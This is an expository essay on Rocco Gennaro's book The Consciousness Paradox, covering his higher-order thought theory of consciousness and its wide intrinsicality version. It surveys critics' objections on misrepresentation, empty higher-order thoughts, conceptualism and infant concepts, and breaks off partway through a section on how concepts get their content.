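# Rocco Gennaro's The Consciousness Paradox: Its Claims and Reception

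## The seven theses and the theory meant to reconcile them

Rocco Gennaro is an American philosopher of mind who has defended the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, or HOT theory, since the 1990s. On this theory, a mental state such as a pain or a wish is conscious when the person in it also has a suitable thought about it. Gennaro set out his version in *Consciousness and Self-Consciousness* (1996), then reworked and extended it in *The Consciousness Paradox* (2012). Jürgen Koller (2012), in a German review also titled *The Consciousness Paradox*, divides the later book into five chapters that develop the theory and defend it against rivals, and four that deal with concepts, infants, animals and the brain, drawing on psychology and neuroscience as well as philosophy.

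The word "conscious" applies both to creatures and to their states. A cat is conscious when it is awake, as opposed to asleep or in a coma. A pain is conscious when there is "something it is like" to have it, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it. Gennaro wants to explain this second kind, called state consciousness. In the interview *Higher-Order Thoughts and The Consciousness Paradox*, he told Richard Bright that a creature may have conscious states without being awake, as in vivid dreaming.

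Suppose someone comes in from the heat and wants a cold drink. Her desire is a first-order state because it is about something in the world, the drink. If she also thinks "I want a drink now", that is a higher-order thought (HOT) because it is about her desire. Such thoughts have the general form "I am in mental state M now". HOT theorists claim that the desire is conscious when she has such a thought about it and unconscious when she does not. She need not notice the thought, and usually she does not.

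Gennaro organises the book around seven theses. In plain words they are:

1. The HOT thesis: some version of HOT theory is true, and with it a form of reductive representationalism, the view that consciousness consists in mental representations of the right kind.
2. The hard thesis: the hard problem of consciousness, that of explaining how or why brain activity (or unconscious mental activity) produces subjective experience, has a solution.
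3. The conceptualism thesis: concepts that the subject possesses structure all conscious experience.
4. The acquisition thesis: people acquire the vast majority of their concepts, though a core group is innate.
5. The infants thesis: some of the mental states of infants are conscious.
6. The animals thesis: the same is true of most animals.
7. The HOT-brain thesis: there is a plausible account of how brains could do what the theory requires, and it can guide research in neuroscience.

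### Where the theses seem to clash

The seven theses contradict one another only given further assumptions, most of them about the mental abilities a higher-order thought requires. To think "I am in mental state M now", one apparently needs a concept of oneself and a concept of the kind of state one is in. Few people think newborns or squirrels have either concept, so the HOT thesis seems to conflict with the infants thesis and the animals thesis. Peter Carruthers, who defends a different higher-order theory, accepts that the conflict is real and that most animals lack conscious experience.

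The conceptualism thesis seems to conflict with the acquisition thesis. If a child can experience nothing without concepts, but must learn nearly all of her concepts from experience, it seems she could never start learning them. Richard Brown raises this worry in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The infants thesis makes the problem harder, because it implies that babies have conscious states before they have had time to learn much.

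Brown puts the HOT, hard, conceptualism and brain theses on one side of the apparent conflict and the acquisition, infants and animals theses on the other. The hard thesis belongs in the first group because Gennaro's solution to the hard problem relies on the concepts in higher-order thoughts. The brain thesis does too, because many researchers look for such thoughts in the prefrontal cortex, where infants and most animals may have too little activity.

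Gennaro holds that all seven theses are true and consistent, so he rejects the assumptions instead. He argues above all that higher-order thoughts require less of a creature than they seem to. His argument therefore depends heavily on what he takes a higher-order thought to be and why he thinks consciousness needs one.

### From awareness to an unconscious thought

Gennaro starts from the transitivity principle, which holds that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. David Rosenthal, the best-known HOT theorist, brought the principle into the debate. Gennaro finds it highly intuitive and supports it by considering its denial. Someone who has a subliminal perception is unaware of having it, and nobody would call that perception conscious. He finds the idea of a conscious state of which its subject is wholly unaware very odd, perhaps contradictory. Gottlieb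 doesn't take the intuition for granted, and in *Transitivity and Transparency* introduces the principle as an "allegedly intuitive idea".

A harder case is a driver whose mind wanders on a long, familiar drive and who may remember little of the road. Gennaro told Bright that she does see the road consciously, with very little attention, though one might say that she sees it unconsciously. He argued that her visual field does not go dark, since she would presumably crash if it did. The absence of a crash proves less than he suggests, because a driver might steer for a while using information she picks up unconsciously. In *Representationalism, peripheral awareness, and the transparency of experience* (2007), he accepts that people with blindsight, who respond to objects they report not seeing, pick up information this way.

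William Lycan, another philosopher in the higher-order tradition, set out the next steps in 2001, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. To be aware of a state is to have it as the object of one's awareness. A mental state has something as its object only if it represents that thing. So awareness of a mental state is a representation of it, and a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents. The premises don't establish that the representation must be another state. They equally allow the awareness to be part of the conscious state, a possibility Gennaro uses later.

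Lycan later gave up the first of these steps. In 2014 he and Sauret argued that the "of" in "aware of" need not mark a representation, because attention may select a state and make the subject aware of it without representing it, perhaps through some relation of acquaintance. Gennaro (2015), in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, answers that acquaintance is harder to understand than what it is supposed to explain. He thinks that if the awareness is a relation at all, it is best treated as a representation, and that an acquaintance theorist who denies it is a relation must explain what else it could be. That is a fair demand on someone who believes in a special inner awareness, but it has less force against someone who thinks that being aware of a toothache is just having a toothache that hurts.

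Gennaro and Rosenthal take the representation to be a thought because it involves concepts, including those of oneself and of the state in question. They add that the awareness must not come from conscious inference. For example, a patient may infer from a session with a psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss. He then has a thought about the desire, but the desire may still not feel like a conscious one. The added condition keeps such cases from counting against the theory.

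If the higher-order thought had to be conscious, it would need a further thought to make it so, and that thought would need another, leading to an infinite regress. The definition would also be circular, since it would explain consciousness in terms of conscious thoughts. Gennaro adopts the standard reply that the higher-order thought is ordinarily unconscious. In *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, his reply to the critics Adams and Shreve, he adds that people rarely apply concepts consciously when they have an experience, and so are not consciously aware of the thoughts that contain those concepts. Making the higher-order thought unconscious stops the regress, but it also means that nobody can confirm the theory by looking inward during ordinary experience.

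Gennaro's own example is his desire to write a good book. While he has no thought about the desire, it is unconscious, though it may still keep him at his desk. It becomes conscious when he also has an unconscious thought that he wants to write a good book. His attention stays on the book or the computer screen, and he is not conscious of thinking about himself. When he stops to consider the desire itself, he is introspecting. His thought about the desire is now conscious, and because a conscious thought needs a thought about it in turn, he also has a third-order thought. That thought is unconscious, so it needs no further thought about it and the series ends.

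Rosenthal has built an argument on these levels. Even someone who rejects HOT theory may agree that an unconscious state comes with no higher-order thought and that introspection involves a conscious one. An ordinary conscious state falls between these two, so it is natural to suppose that it comes with an unconscious higher-order thought. The argument will persuade only those who already think that higher-order thinking separates the levels. A first-order theorist can accept this account of introspection and still say that something else makes the desire conscious to begin with.

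### One state with two parts

Gennaro and Rosenthal largely agree up to this point, but they disagree about whether the higher-order thought is part of the conscious state. For Rosenthal, a mental state M is conscious if and only if its subject has a distinct, unconscious state that suitably represents M. Consciousness is then extrinsic to M, much as being to the left of a lamp is extrinsic to a chair. On Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view, M is conscious if and only if its subject has a suitable unconscious thought about M, and M and that thought are both proper parts of one complex conscious state. He calls the higher-order part a metapsychological thought, or MET. The view is "wide" because the conscious state includes both parts.

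The conscious desire to write a good book is thus a single state made up of the desire, which is about the book, and a MET, which is about the desire. In introspection, the MET is itself conscious and has an unconscious MET of its own, and Gennaro describes the conscious MET as entirely distinct from the state it is about.

One attraction of this arrangement is that, from the inside, consciousness seems to be a feature of an experience itself and not of its relation to something else. In *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs* (2015), a reply to the philosopher David Pereplyotchik, Gennaro adds that it is odd to think something wholly outside a state could make that state conscious. He expects scientists who discover the neural correlates of consciousness to treat them as parts of conscious brain states. Rosenthal had warned that if consciousness were intrinsic to mental states,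 it would be simple and impossible to analyse. The warning has little force against Gennaro's version, which has two parts and a relation between them.

A reader may still suspect that this is only Rosenthal's theory with its two states counted as one. Koller calls the theories scarcely distinguishable apart from the status they give to consciousness. Gennaro replies that the two parts affect each other. On his account, perception passively supplies input, the concepts in the MET shape what the experience is like, and feedback loops in the brain connect the two. He also denies that there is any conscious experience when a higher-order thought has no target, whereas Rosenthal thinks there can be.

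Brown traces this disagreement to an ambiguity in the transitivity principle. Gennaro reads it as requiring awareness of a particular state, which must exist if one is to be aware of it, whereas Rosenthal reads it as requiring awareness of oneself as being in a state, which is possible even when one is not in it. Gennaro wants to explain how a given state becomes conscious, while Rosenthal wants to explain how a person's mental life appears to her. The two philosophers do differ, but it is less clear that the distinction between parts and wholes explains why. A theorist could require the target state to exist and still treat it as separate from the thought about it, with the feedback loops as causal interactions between them. Gennaro himself says that defenders of the extrinsic view could and should adopt much of what he says about misrepresentation. At the end of his reply to Pereplyotchik,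 he concludes that his view is superior to Rosenthal's "or at least just as plausible".

Rosenthal's objection to the intrinsic view concerns mental attitudes. Suppose someone consciously doubts whether it is raining. On HOT theory she has a thought that she is in doubt, and in that thought she affirms something. Rosenthal argues that a single state cannot be both a doubt and an affirmation, so the doubt and the thought about it must be two states. According to Koller, Gennaro replies that one state can represent both the first-order and the higher-order content. Koller is not persuaded, and the reply as he reports it does seem to miss the point, since the objection was about attitudes and not contents. A better answer is that the state has parts, and the doubting can belong to M and the affirming to the MET, as one letter can contain a question and a statement. Rosenthal could still ask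 what attitude the whole state has. Pereplyotchik raised the objection again, stressing that we normally tell mental states apart by their attitudes, and Gennaro answered that he had little to add to what he had said in the book.

Koller also asks how qualitative states could begin before they become conscious if their consciousness is part of them. He takes Benjamin Libet's experiments to suggest that they do begin earlier, because measurable unconscious activity preceded conscious processes by up to half a second. Gennaro's account seems able to allow for this delay, since M can exist unconsciously for a time and become conscious when it joins a complex state.

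Koller's criticism of Gennaro's account of introspection is harder to answer. Gennaro borrows Kant's distinction between sensibility, which passively receives information, and understanding, which applies concepts to it. He holds that a state becomes conscious when an unconscious MET applies concepts to it. But when he introspects his wish to write a good book, his thought about the wish is itself conscious. Koller objects that a conscious state now has a role Gennaro had reserved for unconscious thoughts. Gennaro replied to him by e-mail that a further, unconscious MET makes the introspective MET conscious, and that the wish is also conscious, in a "somewhat different sense", as the object of a conscious MET. Koller remained sceptical. The reply shows where concepts are applied, but it leaves Gennaro with two senses in which a mental state can be conscious, although he set out to explain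 what makes any state conscious.

### The rival theories

Michael Tye tries to explain consciousness without higher-order states. On his first-order theory, an experience is conscious when its content is "poised", or ready to affect beliefs and desires directly, as when a feeling of hunger immediately leads to a desire to eat. Gennaro objects that being poised depends on what a state does, not on what it represents, so Tye has not explained consciousness in representational terms, as he meant to. Gennaro also argues that a readiness to have effects cannot explain why a state is conscious at this moment.

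He makes the latter complaint against Carruthers too. On Carruthers's dispositional theory, a perception is conscious when it enters a short-term memory store from which it could cause higher-order thoughts, whether or not it does so. Gennaro sides with Rosenthal, who says that someone merely disposed to think about a thing is "only potentially conscious of it". Carruthers replies that what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it, so a perception of red available to a system with concepts of experience gains a second content, "seems red", without any further thought.

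Carruthers also has a reason to avoid actual thoughts, since a mind would need an enormous number of them to cover everything it experiences at once. Gennaro and Rosenthal answer that experience is much less rich than it seems, and Koller agrees. That lowers the number of thoughts required but leaves open how many a brain can manage.

David Armstrong and, for many years, Lycan held that the higher-order state is a kind of inner perception. Critics point out that people have no organ for such perception and that, unlike seeing and hearing, it has no sensory quality of its own. Gennaro objects that perception is too passive. He argues that something has to apply concepts to sensory input and that only thought can do this. Lycan has since given up the theory for a different reason. He now thinks attention is enough by itself.

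Gennaro devotes the most effort to the theories closest to his own. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher, held that every conscious state is directed at itself as well as at its object. Gennaro objects that if the awareness of a state is the state itself, that awareness cannot explain what makes the state conscious. Koller thinks this objection is unfair because Brentano denied that there are unconscious mental states, and so did not have to explain how an unconscious state becomes conscious.

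Uriah Kriegel has revived Brentano's idea under the name self-representationalism. Like Gennaro, he puts the awareness of a conscious state inside the state itself, but he thinks this awareness is also conscious, at the edge of attention. In his 2007 paper, Gennaro accepts that we can be conscious of things outside the focus of our attention. A listener intent on a guitar solo still hears the bass and drums, someone thinking about her desire for more cake may feel guilty in the background, and someone lost in thought at a lecture still hears the lecturer. But he denies that a person attending to the world also has a peripheral conscious awareness of her own experience. He finds no such awareness when he attends to a band in concert or builds a bookcase.

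Koller doubts that attention must be directed either inward or outward at any one time. He imagines a memory artist who pictures the digits of pi going by while also taking in a magazine headline. But Gennaro already accepts a similar case, the daydreamer at the lecture. His dispute with Kriegel is about the opposite case, inner awareness while attention is directed outward. Neither side has good evidence about this, because anyone who checks for inner awareness has already turned her attention inward.

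Koller concludes that Gennaro's criticisms do not stop the wide intrinsicality view from counting as a version of Kriegel's theory. The two views are very close in structure. By 2009 Kriegel held that one part of a conscious state represents its world-directed part, so the state represents itself only indirectly. The two theories still differ on whether this awareness is conscious. Gennaro has a reason to insist that it is not, since an unconscious awareness ends the regress, while a peripherally conscious one seems to need its own explanation.

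## When the higher-order thought is wrong or has no target

Thoughts can be mistaken, so if people are aware of their mental states by having thoughts about them, they could presumably be wrong about which states they are in. The philosopher Joseph Levine used this possibility as a test case for higher-order theories. In his example, someone looks at a diskette case. Her first-order visual state represents green, but her higher-order thought is "I am seeing red". She might consciously experience red, green, or no colour at all.

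Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg, who has defended Rosenthal's theory against its critics, think she would experience red. Their survey *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that what an experience is like for someone depends on how she is aware of it, and this woman is aware of herself as seeing red. Richard Brown explains in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that, on Rosenthal's view, her green state would still make her behave as though she were seeing green. But it would add nothing to what her experience is like, so it is puzzling that a theory of conscious states should need it.

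If she experiences green instead, the first-order state matters again, but her experience would be the same whatever higher-order thought she had about it. That result suits a first-order theorist such as Tye, but it gives a HOT theorist no obvious reason to mention the thought.

Gennaro holds that she has no conscious experience of colour. This avoids having to choose between the two states, but it is strange that she has a working visual system, a visual state and a thought about that state, yet experiences no colour because the two disagree. Woolley's (2014) master's thesis, *A Critical Assessment of the Higher Order Thought Theory of Consciousness*, quotes a weaker version from Gennaro's book. If only some of the concepts fail to match, only "that aspect of the conscious state would not exist". The woman might then see the shape of the diskette case but not its colour. Such an experience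 is hard to imagine, since even a grey case looks grey.

### Thoughts about states that do not exist

Suppose she has no visual state at all, but still has the thought "I am seeing red". Philosophers call this an empty or targetless thought. Rosenthal and Weisberg say her experience would be just like seeing red, while Gennaro says she would have no experience.

Gennaro objects to their answer on several grounds, which he repeats in his 2015 reply to Pereplyotchik. HOT theory was supposed to explain consciousness by a relation between two unconscious states, but when the target is missing there is only one. The missing first-order state is also the one that was supposed to be conscious. The higher-order thought is itself unconscious, and Rosenthal says that such thoughts have no sensory qualities, so Gennaro cannot see how one could produce an experience of red by itself.

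Ned Block argued in a related objection in 2011 that HOT theorists treat a suitable higher-order thought as sufficient for a conscious state, but also require a conscious state to be the object of such a thought. An empty thought meets the first condition and fails the second, so Block concluded that the theory contradicts itself. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, answers that Rosenthal never accepted the second condition in that form. On this reading, an existing sensory state becomes conscious only if there is a thought about it, but a thought can also produce the appearance of a sensory state that does not exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare the woman to Macbeth, who is in a sense aware of a dagger that isn't there. They hold that she is aware of a visual state in the same sense, and they accept that one can be in a conscious state that does not exist.

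To avoid calling a non-existent state conscious, Gottlieb (2020), in *On ambitious higher-order theories of consciousness*, proposes that the higher-order state is the one in virtue of which there is something it is like for the subject. That state does exist, but she is not aware of it, so the proposal gives up the transitivity principle in its usual form. Gennaro could not accept this, since the principle is his starting point.

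Coleman thinks Rosenthal's view is consistent but has a different problem. He imagines a woman with blindsight who gains conscious vision through an operation. She now has a visual state representing a red London bus and a higher-order thought about that state. Then the visual state is destroyed, but the thought continues. On Rosenthal's theory, her experience stays the same, so she notices no change. Coleman concludes that she was never conscious of the visual state itself, even when it was there. He compares her to someone who sees a sheet of velvet pressed around a model rabbit. That person learns the rabbit's shape but sees only the velvet, as becomes clear when someone removes the rabbit and the velvet keeps its shape.

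On Gennaro's theory, the woman's experience would stop when the visual state did, so he seems to escape this objection. Coleman doubts that Gennaro escapes it completely. He argues that in all the major higher-order theories, whether they posit one state or two, the higher-order representation supplies the qualities of experience, so requiring the sensory state to be present does not bring that state's own qualities into consciousness. In Coleman's own theory, the higher-order state "quotes" the sensory state by embedding it, so that the sensory qualities themselves appear in consciousness.

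### How much has to match

Gennaro's simple rule, that a mismatch produces no conscious state, would rule out too much. People often see things without identifying them fully, or identify them in more detail than their senses seem to supply. Later in the book, on page 180, he therefore gives a more qualified rule. The content of a higher-order thought determines how its subject experiences something, provided that one of these conditions holds:

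- the concepts in the thought match those in the first-order state, fully or partly;
- the thought contains more specific concepts than the first-order state, as "crimson" is more specific than "red";
- the first-order state contains more specific concepts than the thought;
- the concepts in the thought can combine to match the concept in the first-order state.

His main illustration is associative agnosia, a condition in which people can see objects but cannot recognise them by sight. In his article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes a patient who looks at a whistle and does not know what it is. The patient still has the concept of a whistle, so his first-order visual state may register a whistle. But his higher-order thought perhaps applies only the concepts "silver", "roundish" and "object". The two states match only partly, and the patient consciously sees a silver,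 roundish object that has lost its meaning. Gennaro also means the rule to cover ambiguous figures, where the lines stay the same but the viewer's concepts change, such as the drawing that looks like a vase one moment and two faces the next.

The qualified rule fits such cases better, but it makes the theory harder to test against the diskette case. Woolley points out that if a first-order state contains only general concepts such as "object" and "colour", many thoughts will match it. Someone looking at a strawberry could think "red strawberry", but "green apple" and "yellow banana" would also match, since each is a more specific version of a coloured object. In his reply to Pereplyotchik, Gennaro says that a mismatch rules out an experience when the two sets of concepts are incompatible, as "all red" and "all green" are. This suggests an answer, but to use it against the green apple, he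 must suppose that the first-order state already represents the strawberry as red, not just as coloured. A more detailed first-order state, however, leaves less for the higher-order thought to add.

### Brown's charge of an ad hoc rule

Brown asks why there should be a matching rule. Gennaro says that the concepts in the higher-order thought determine what an experience is like. In the diskette case, the woman has such a thought, a visual state, and a relation between them. If the thought "I am seeing red" is enough to make her experience red when her visual state is red, it should also be enough when her visual state is green. And if it is, Brown sees no reason why it should fail when she has no visual state. He concludes that Gennaro added the matching rule only to save his theory, and that misrepresentation is a reason to prefer Rosenthal's.

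Gennaro does have a reason, which Brown reports and finds insufficient. The thought is about a state of seeing red, and she has no such state, so there is nothing for the thought to make conscious. This is less arbitrary than Brown suggests, because Gennaro, unlike Rosenthal, aims to explain how an existing state becomes conscious. Brown's criticism is stronger against the claim that the thought's concepts determine what experience is like. If they do, Gennaro needs to explain why they determine nothing here. The absence of a red state explains this only if that state would have contributed some of the redness. But then Brown can ask why a red state does not contribute redness without any higher-order thought.

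Brown sees a further problem in Gennaro's treatment of introspection. Gennaro allows that someone who consciously sees red might, through a mistaken introspective thought, seem to herself to be seeing green. Brown asks why a mistaken thought should produce an appearance in this case but not one level down. He suspects that Gennaro is relying on an intuition that people cannot be wrong about ordinary experience in this way.

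In the book, and again in 2015, Gennaro answers that an introspective thought is conscious and an ordinary higher-order thought is not. A person who hallucinates has a conscious state that misrepresents the world. Mistaken introspection is the inner equivalent, because it is a conscious state that misrepresents one's own mind. A lone unconscious thought is not equivalent to either. This is a good reply to anyone who supports Rosenthal's verdict simply by pointing to hallucination. It does not fully answer Brown, because on Gennaro's theory an introspective thought is itself conscious because of a further, unconscious thought. His rule should apply to those two thoughts as well, and if they do not match there should be no introspection at all. So he has to say that the mistake is a mismatch between the introspective thought and the state it is about. He can, because he treats these as separate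 states and requires matching only between the parts of a single state. But that raises the question of why being parts of one state should rule out error.

### Pereplyotchik and the missing glue

David Pereplyotchik pressed this question in a long critical review of the book. He accused Gennaro of an "intrinsic-ergo-accurate fallacy", the assumption that a higher-order thought must be accurate because it is part of the state it describes. But things can misdescribe themselves, as in Woolley's example "this sentence consists of four words", which has six. Woolley also imagines a painting that depicts the gallery where it hangs but shows the wrong floor.

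Pereplyotchik also argued that mistaken higher-order thoughts help explain real phenomena. One of his examples is dental fear, in which patients report pain although an anaesthetic has numbed the tooth. On Rosenthal's explanation, they feel fear and the vibration of the drill and are aware of these as pain. Another example is perceptual learning, as when a trained taster finds more in a wine than she used to. He also cites rare cases of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost their sight have vivid visual hallucinations. If the damage has left such a person with no suitable first-order visual state, the hallucination seems to result from an empty higher-order thought.

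In his reply, Gennaro denies that he ever inferred the thought's accuracy from its being part of the state. He had written only that misrepresentation "seems" harder to make sense of on his view, and had tried not to rely much on this point. He also accepts that mismatches sometimes occur. He had said that misrepresentations "cannot occur", but he meant that they cannot occur and still result in a conscious state. He now narrows this claim further, to say that they cannot result in an experience that reflects incompatible concepts. He says that sentences and pictures are poor analogies because they are neither psychological nor neurological.

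These answers meet the charge that he thinks higher-order thoughts are infallible. They do not explain why a clash of concepts should abolish an experience rather than make it misleading. The reply also does not address dental fear, perceptual learning or Charles Bonnet syndrome. His rule on page 180 can handle perceptual learning, because it allows the thought to contain finer concepts than the first-order state. Dental fear is harder for him to explain. If the patient's first-order states are fear and a feeling of vibration, "pain" does not look like a more specific concept for either of them, yet the patient insists that it hurts. Gennaro could say that there is some first-order pain after all, but he would need evidence for it. He could also say that the patient is mistaken in introspection, but that requires the patient to be introspecting.

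The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had already published a symposium on the book in 2013. William Seager wrote on transitivity, introspection and concepts. Robert Van Gulick wrote on rival views of consciousness and self-awareness, and Weisberg on "a problem of intimacy". Gennaro replied to all three, defending HOT theory and the wide intrinsicality view.

The 2025 survey still discusses how closely the thought is tied to its target. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that Gennaro's view is either Rosenthal's in different words or needs some further "glue" to guarantee that the target exists and matches the thought, and they find it unclear what that glue could be. Gennaro's best candidate is feedback in the brain. If a higher-order thought cannot form without suitable signals from a first-order state, empty thoughts will not occur, and severe mismatches may not either. Weisberg and Rosenthal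 reply that this may miss the point. Even if mismatches never happen, one can ask what would determine the experience if they did, and the answer shows what determines it in normal cases. They think it is the higher-order thought alone. Both are parties to the dispute, but their reply is sound as far as it goes. Feedback might explain why thought and target usually agree without explaining why there would be no experience if they disagreed.

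Weisberg and Rosenthal also offer evidence that mismatches happen. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in something they are looking at. They may seem to themselves to see the old feature while their visual system demonstrably registers the new one. Weisberg and Rosenthal take this as strong support for higher-order theories, which allow awareness to differ from perception. If they are right, the experiments count against Gennaro's version, because the participants clearly have a conscious experience. He could reply that the visual system may also keep a trace of the old feature, so that the higher-order thought still has a matching target. To decide between the two versions, experimenters would need to rule out such a trace.

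### Why rocks do not become conscious

Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, and in 1993 Alvin Goldman asked why thinking about a mental state should make that state conscious. If HOT theorists need to add something to explain the difference, perhaps that addition explains consciousness, rather than the higher-order thought.

Gennaro first answers that HOT theory is only about mental states, and a rock is not one. He also thinks that the object of the thought must be special, as well as the thought itself. Woolley reconstructs the rest of the answer from Gennaro's account of the complex state. A thing can become conscious only by joining with a higher-order thought in one such state, and to do that it must be a brain process with content that the thought's concepts can match. A rock has no content, so it would not qualify even if it were lodged in someone's skull.

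This explains why thinking about a rock does not make it conscious. Brown objects that it does not explain why thinking about a mental state does make that state conscious, which was the more important half of Goldman's question. He thinks Rosenthal has a better answer. For Rosenthal, a state's being conscious just consists in one's being aware of oneself as being in it, not in a new property that the thought gives the state. Nobody can be aware of herself as being in a rock.

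But people can be in states that are not mental. Someone might think "I am in a state of metabolising bilirubin", which her liver does, without that liver state becoming conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal respond that liver states may be unable to trigger the right kind of immediate, spontaneous awareness. That is plausible, but it adds a condition on what can cause the thought, so Rosenthal's answer is less self-sufficient than Brown suggests. Gennaro's requirement of matching content deals with livers and rocks in the same way. Neither side has yet explained why thinking about a suitable state feels like anything.

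### Concepts and the hard problem

Gennaro regards that last question as closely related to the hard problem. His answer relies on his view that higher-order thoughts make states conscious by applying concepts to them. When he looks at a brown tree, he has an unconscious thought such as "I am seeing a brown tree now". He consciously experiences the tree as a brown tree partly because that thought applies the concepts "brown" and "tree" to the input from his eyes. He says that conscious experience presupposes the concepts in higher-order thoughts, and that these concepts are mainly responsible for what that experience is like.

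In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gennaro writes that HOT theory first explains consciousness in terms of other mental states and leaves the brain's role to a second step. He therefore thinks it avoids the usual objection to theories that try to explain experience directly in terms of neurons. Some other higher-order theorists try to explain only the difference between conscious and unconscious states, and account for sensory qualities separately.

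One can ask why applying concepts should produce experience, when it could happen without any. According to Brown, Gennaro says in the book that this is "not a legitimate question" because the explanation stops there. Every explanation stops somewhere, but this one stops before it reaches the hard problem. Saying that concepts are "presupposed" by experience does not help either, because it implies only that experience requires concepts, not that applying them is enough to produce it. Gennaro himself states the connection conditionally in *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, where he writes that if HOT theory is true, every first-order conscious state comes with a higher-order thought.

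Brown's own objection is that first-order states can contain concepts too. An unconscious perception might already represent a tree as brown, so Gennaro must explain why "brown" produces an experience only when it occurs in a higher-order thought. Brown thinks that Rosenthal can explain this. On Rosenthal's view, concepts in a first-order state make someone aware of the tree, while concepts in a higher-order thought make her aware of herself as seeing it, and consciousness is a matter of how one's own mental life appears. This explanation goes a step further than Gennaro's because it gives a reason why the higher level should matter, but it assumes that consciousness is a kind of appearance that an unconscious thought can create by itself. That assumption is about as hard to accept as the claim Gennaro leaves unexplained, since someone troubled by the hard problem will ask why such an appearance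 should feel like anything.

Gennaro thinks that if a hard problem remains, it has more to do with how people acquire concepts in the first place.

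## Concepts, infants and animals

Gennaro accepts that, if he is right about concepts, a creature without any could experience nothing. In *H.O.T. Theory, Concepts, and Synesthesia* (2016), he defines conceptualism as the view that whenever someone has a perceptual experience, her concepts are enough to specify its content fully. He adds that conceptualism does not follow automatically from HOT theory, though the two fit together "hand in glove".

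To get from one to the other, Gennaro needs the premise behind his matching rule, that the content of a higher-order thought determines how its subject experiences things. Thoughts consist of concepts, and a subject can think only with concepts she has, so her concepts determine how her experience seems to her.

Gennaro supports the premise with cases in which learning changes experience. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he borrows Rosenthal's example of a wine-tasting course. A student who acquires concepts such as "dry" and "heavy" can use them in her higher-order thoughts, and wine then tastes different to her. A botanist likewise sees more in a forest than other walkers do. These cases show that concepts influence experience. But conceptualism requires concepts to account for everything an experience represents, and the wine already tasted of something before the course. Gennaro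 can reply that the student had coarser concepts then, which captured a coarser taste. The examples fit that reply and the view that concepts sharpen a partly non-conceptual experience equally well.

Fine shades of colour are a harder test, because people can tell apart many more shades than they have general concepts for. Many conceptualists answer that a viewer can form the concept "that shade" on the spot by attending to the shade. Gennaro prefers another answer, which he gave in comments on a blog post by the philosopher Eva Schmidt, *Conceptualism Can’t Account for the Phenomenology of Hallucination*. On his account, someone who sees a shade called red 27 alone may see it only as a kind of dark red. When she sees it beside the almost identical red 28, she can also apply the concept "lighter" or "darker", and so sees it as a more specific shade. Schmidt objected that the shade is visually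 present to the viewer in only one way, whichever concepts she uses. Gennaro thinks it may not look quite the same both times. He suggests this could explain why people find it hard to identify an exact shade again later, though poor memory would explain that too.

Schmidt also asked why believing that something is red does not feel like seeing it, if the same concepts occur in both. Gennaro answered that beliefs lack the sensory first-order part that perceptions have. That is sensible, but it suggests that the sensory part adds something to the experience of seeing red that the concepts do not.

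### How anyone could learn the concept RED

A child presumably acquires the concept of red by looking at red things. But if conceptualism is true, she cannot consciously see anything as red until she has that concept. Gennaro calls this the priority argument because it concerns whether the concept or the experience comes first.

Adams and Shreve (2017), in *Reply to Gennaro*, press the objection with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who did not know what an armadillo was when he first saw one and formed the concept from how the animal looked. They argue that on Gennaro's theory nothing specific to armadillos could have appeared in that experience, so Dretske would have had nothing to learn the concept from. Gennaro replies in *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory* that one can see an armadillo without seeing it as an armadillo, just as a baby in a crib can see a mobile without seeing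 it as a mobile. This reply works for armadillos because a person who lacks that concept can still see an animal with a certain shape. It works less well for RED, because it is not obvious which simpler concepts could replace it.

The rest of Gennaro's answer concerns where concepts come from. He first treats having a concept as a matter of degree. Someone with a concept must at least be able to recognise the things it applies to and distinguish them from other things, which people can do more or less well. A toddler who sorts red blocks from blue ones but puts the orange ones with the red already has some grasp of RED. An infant therefore does not need an adult's concepts to have experiences.

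He then argues that a core stock of concepts is innate. According to Brown's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these include the concepts of object, substance, space, motion, shape, time, persistence, cause, number, self, negation and existence. With these concepts, a newborn could have a coherent experience of an object moving through space.

Developmental psychology offers some support for this. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, rejects the empiricist assumption that all concept learning starts from a sensory vocabulary, and holds that some innate representations are already conceptual. Elizabeth Spelke, in *Precis of What Babies Know*, argues that infants have core knowledge on which later learning builds, and that other animals probably share our most abstract concepts. But such research has mostly examined how infants represent the world around them, so it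 is better evidence that they have the concepts OBJECT and NUMBER than that they have the concept SELF, which higher-order thoughts require.

Gennaro thinks people acquire the rest of their concepts, often unconsciously. He calls this the implicit learning theory, or TILT. A child's visual system can register red before she consciously sees it. If these unconscious perceptions leave her with a representation that she can use in higher-order thoughts, she will begin to see red things as red. She needs the concept for conscious perception but can acquire it through unconscious perception, so the account is not circular.

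The answer is coherent, but it needs evidence that someone can acquire a first concept of a quality from unconscious perception alone. Ordinary experiments on implicit learning do not provide this, because the adults in them usually see the material consciously and are unaware only of the pattern they are learning. The answer also seems to imply, oddly, that newborns have visual experiences without any colour, since Brown's list of innate concepts contains no colours. That would be a greater difference from adult experience than the coarseness Gennaro attributes to infants' experiences.

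Ned Block has used infants' colour vision to argue against conceptualism. He argues that infants perceive colours in categories but do not use concepts of those categories, so their perception must be partly non-conceptual. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* sets out this argument and rejects it. Gennaro can reply, on his minimal account of concepts, that if telling red things from others is much of what it takes to have the concept RED, then infants who do so have the concept to some degree. But "concept" then covers quite simple perceptual abilities, which makes conceptualism a weaker claim than it first seemed.

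### What makes a concept a concept of trees

A child learning about trees will sometimes mistake a shrub for one. Gennaro has to explain why her new representation is still a concept of trees rather than of trees and certain shrubs. He appeals to the representation's history, in an account he calls past relative frequency. According to Brown's summary, a representation is the concept TREE if trees have been more efficient at causing it than members of other classes have.

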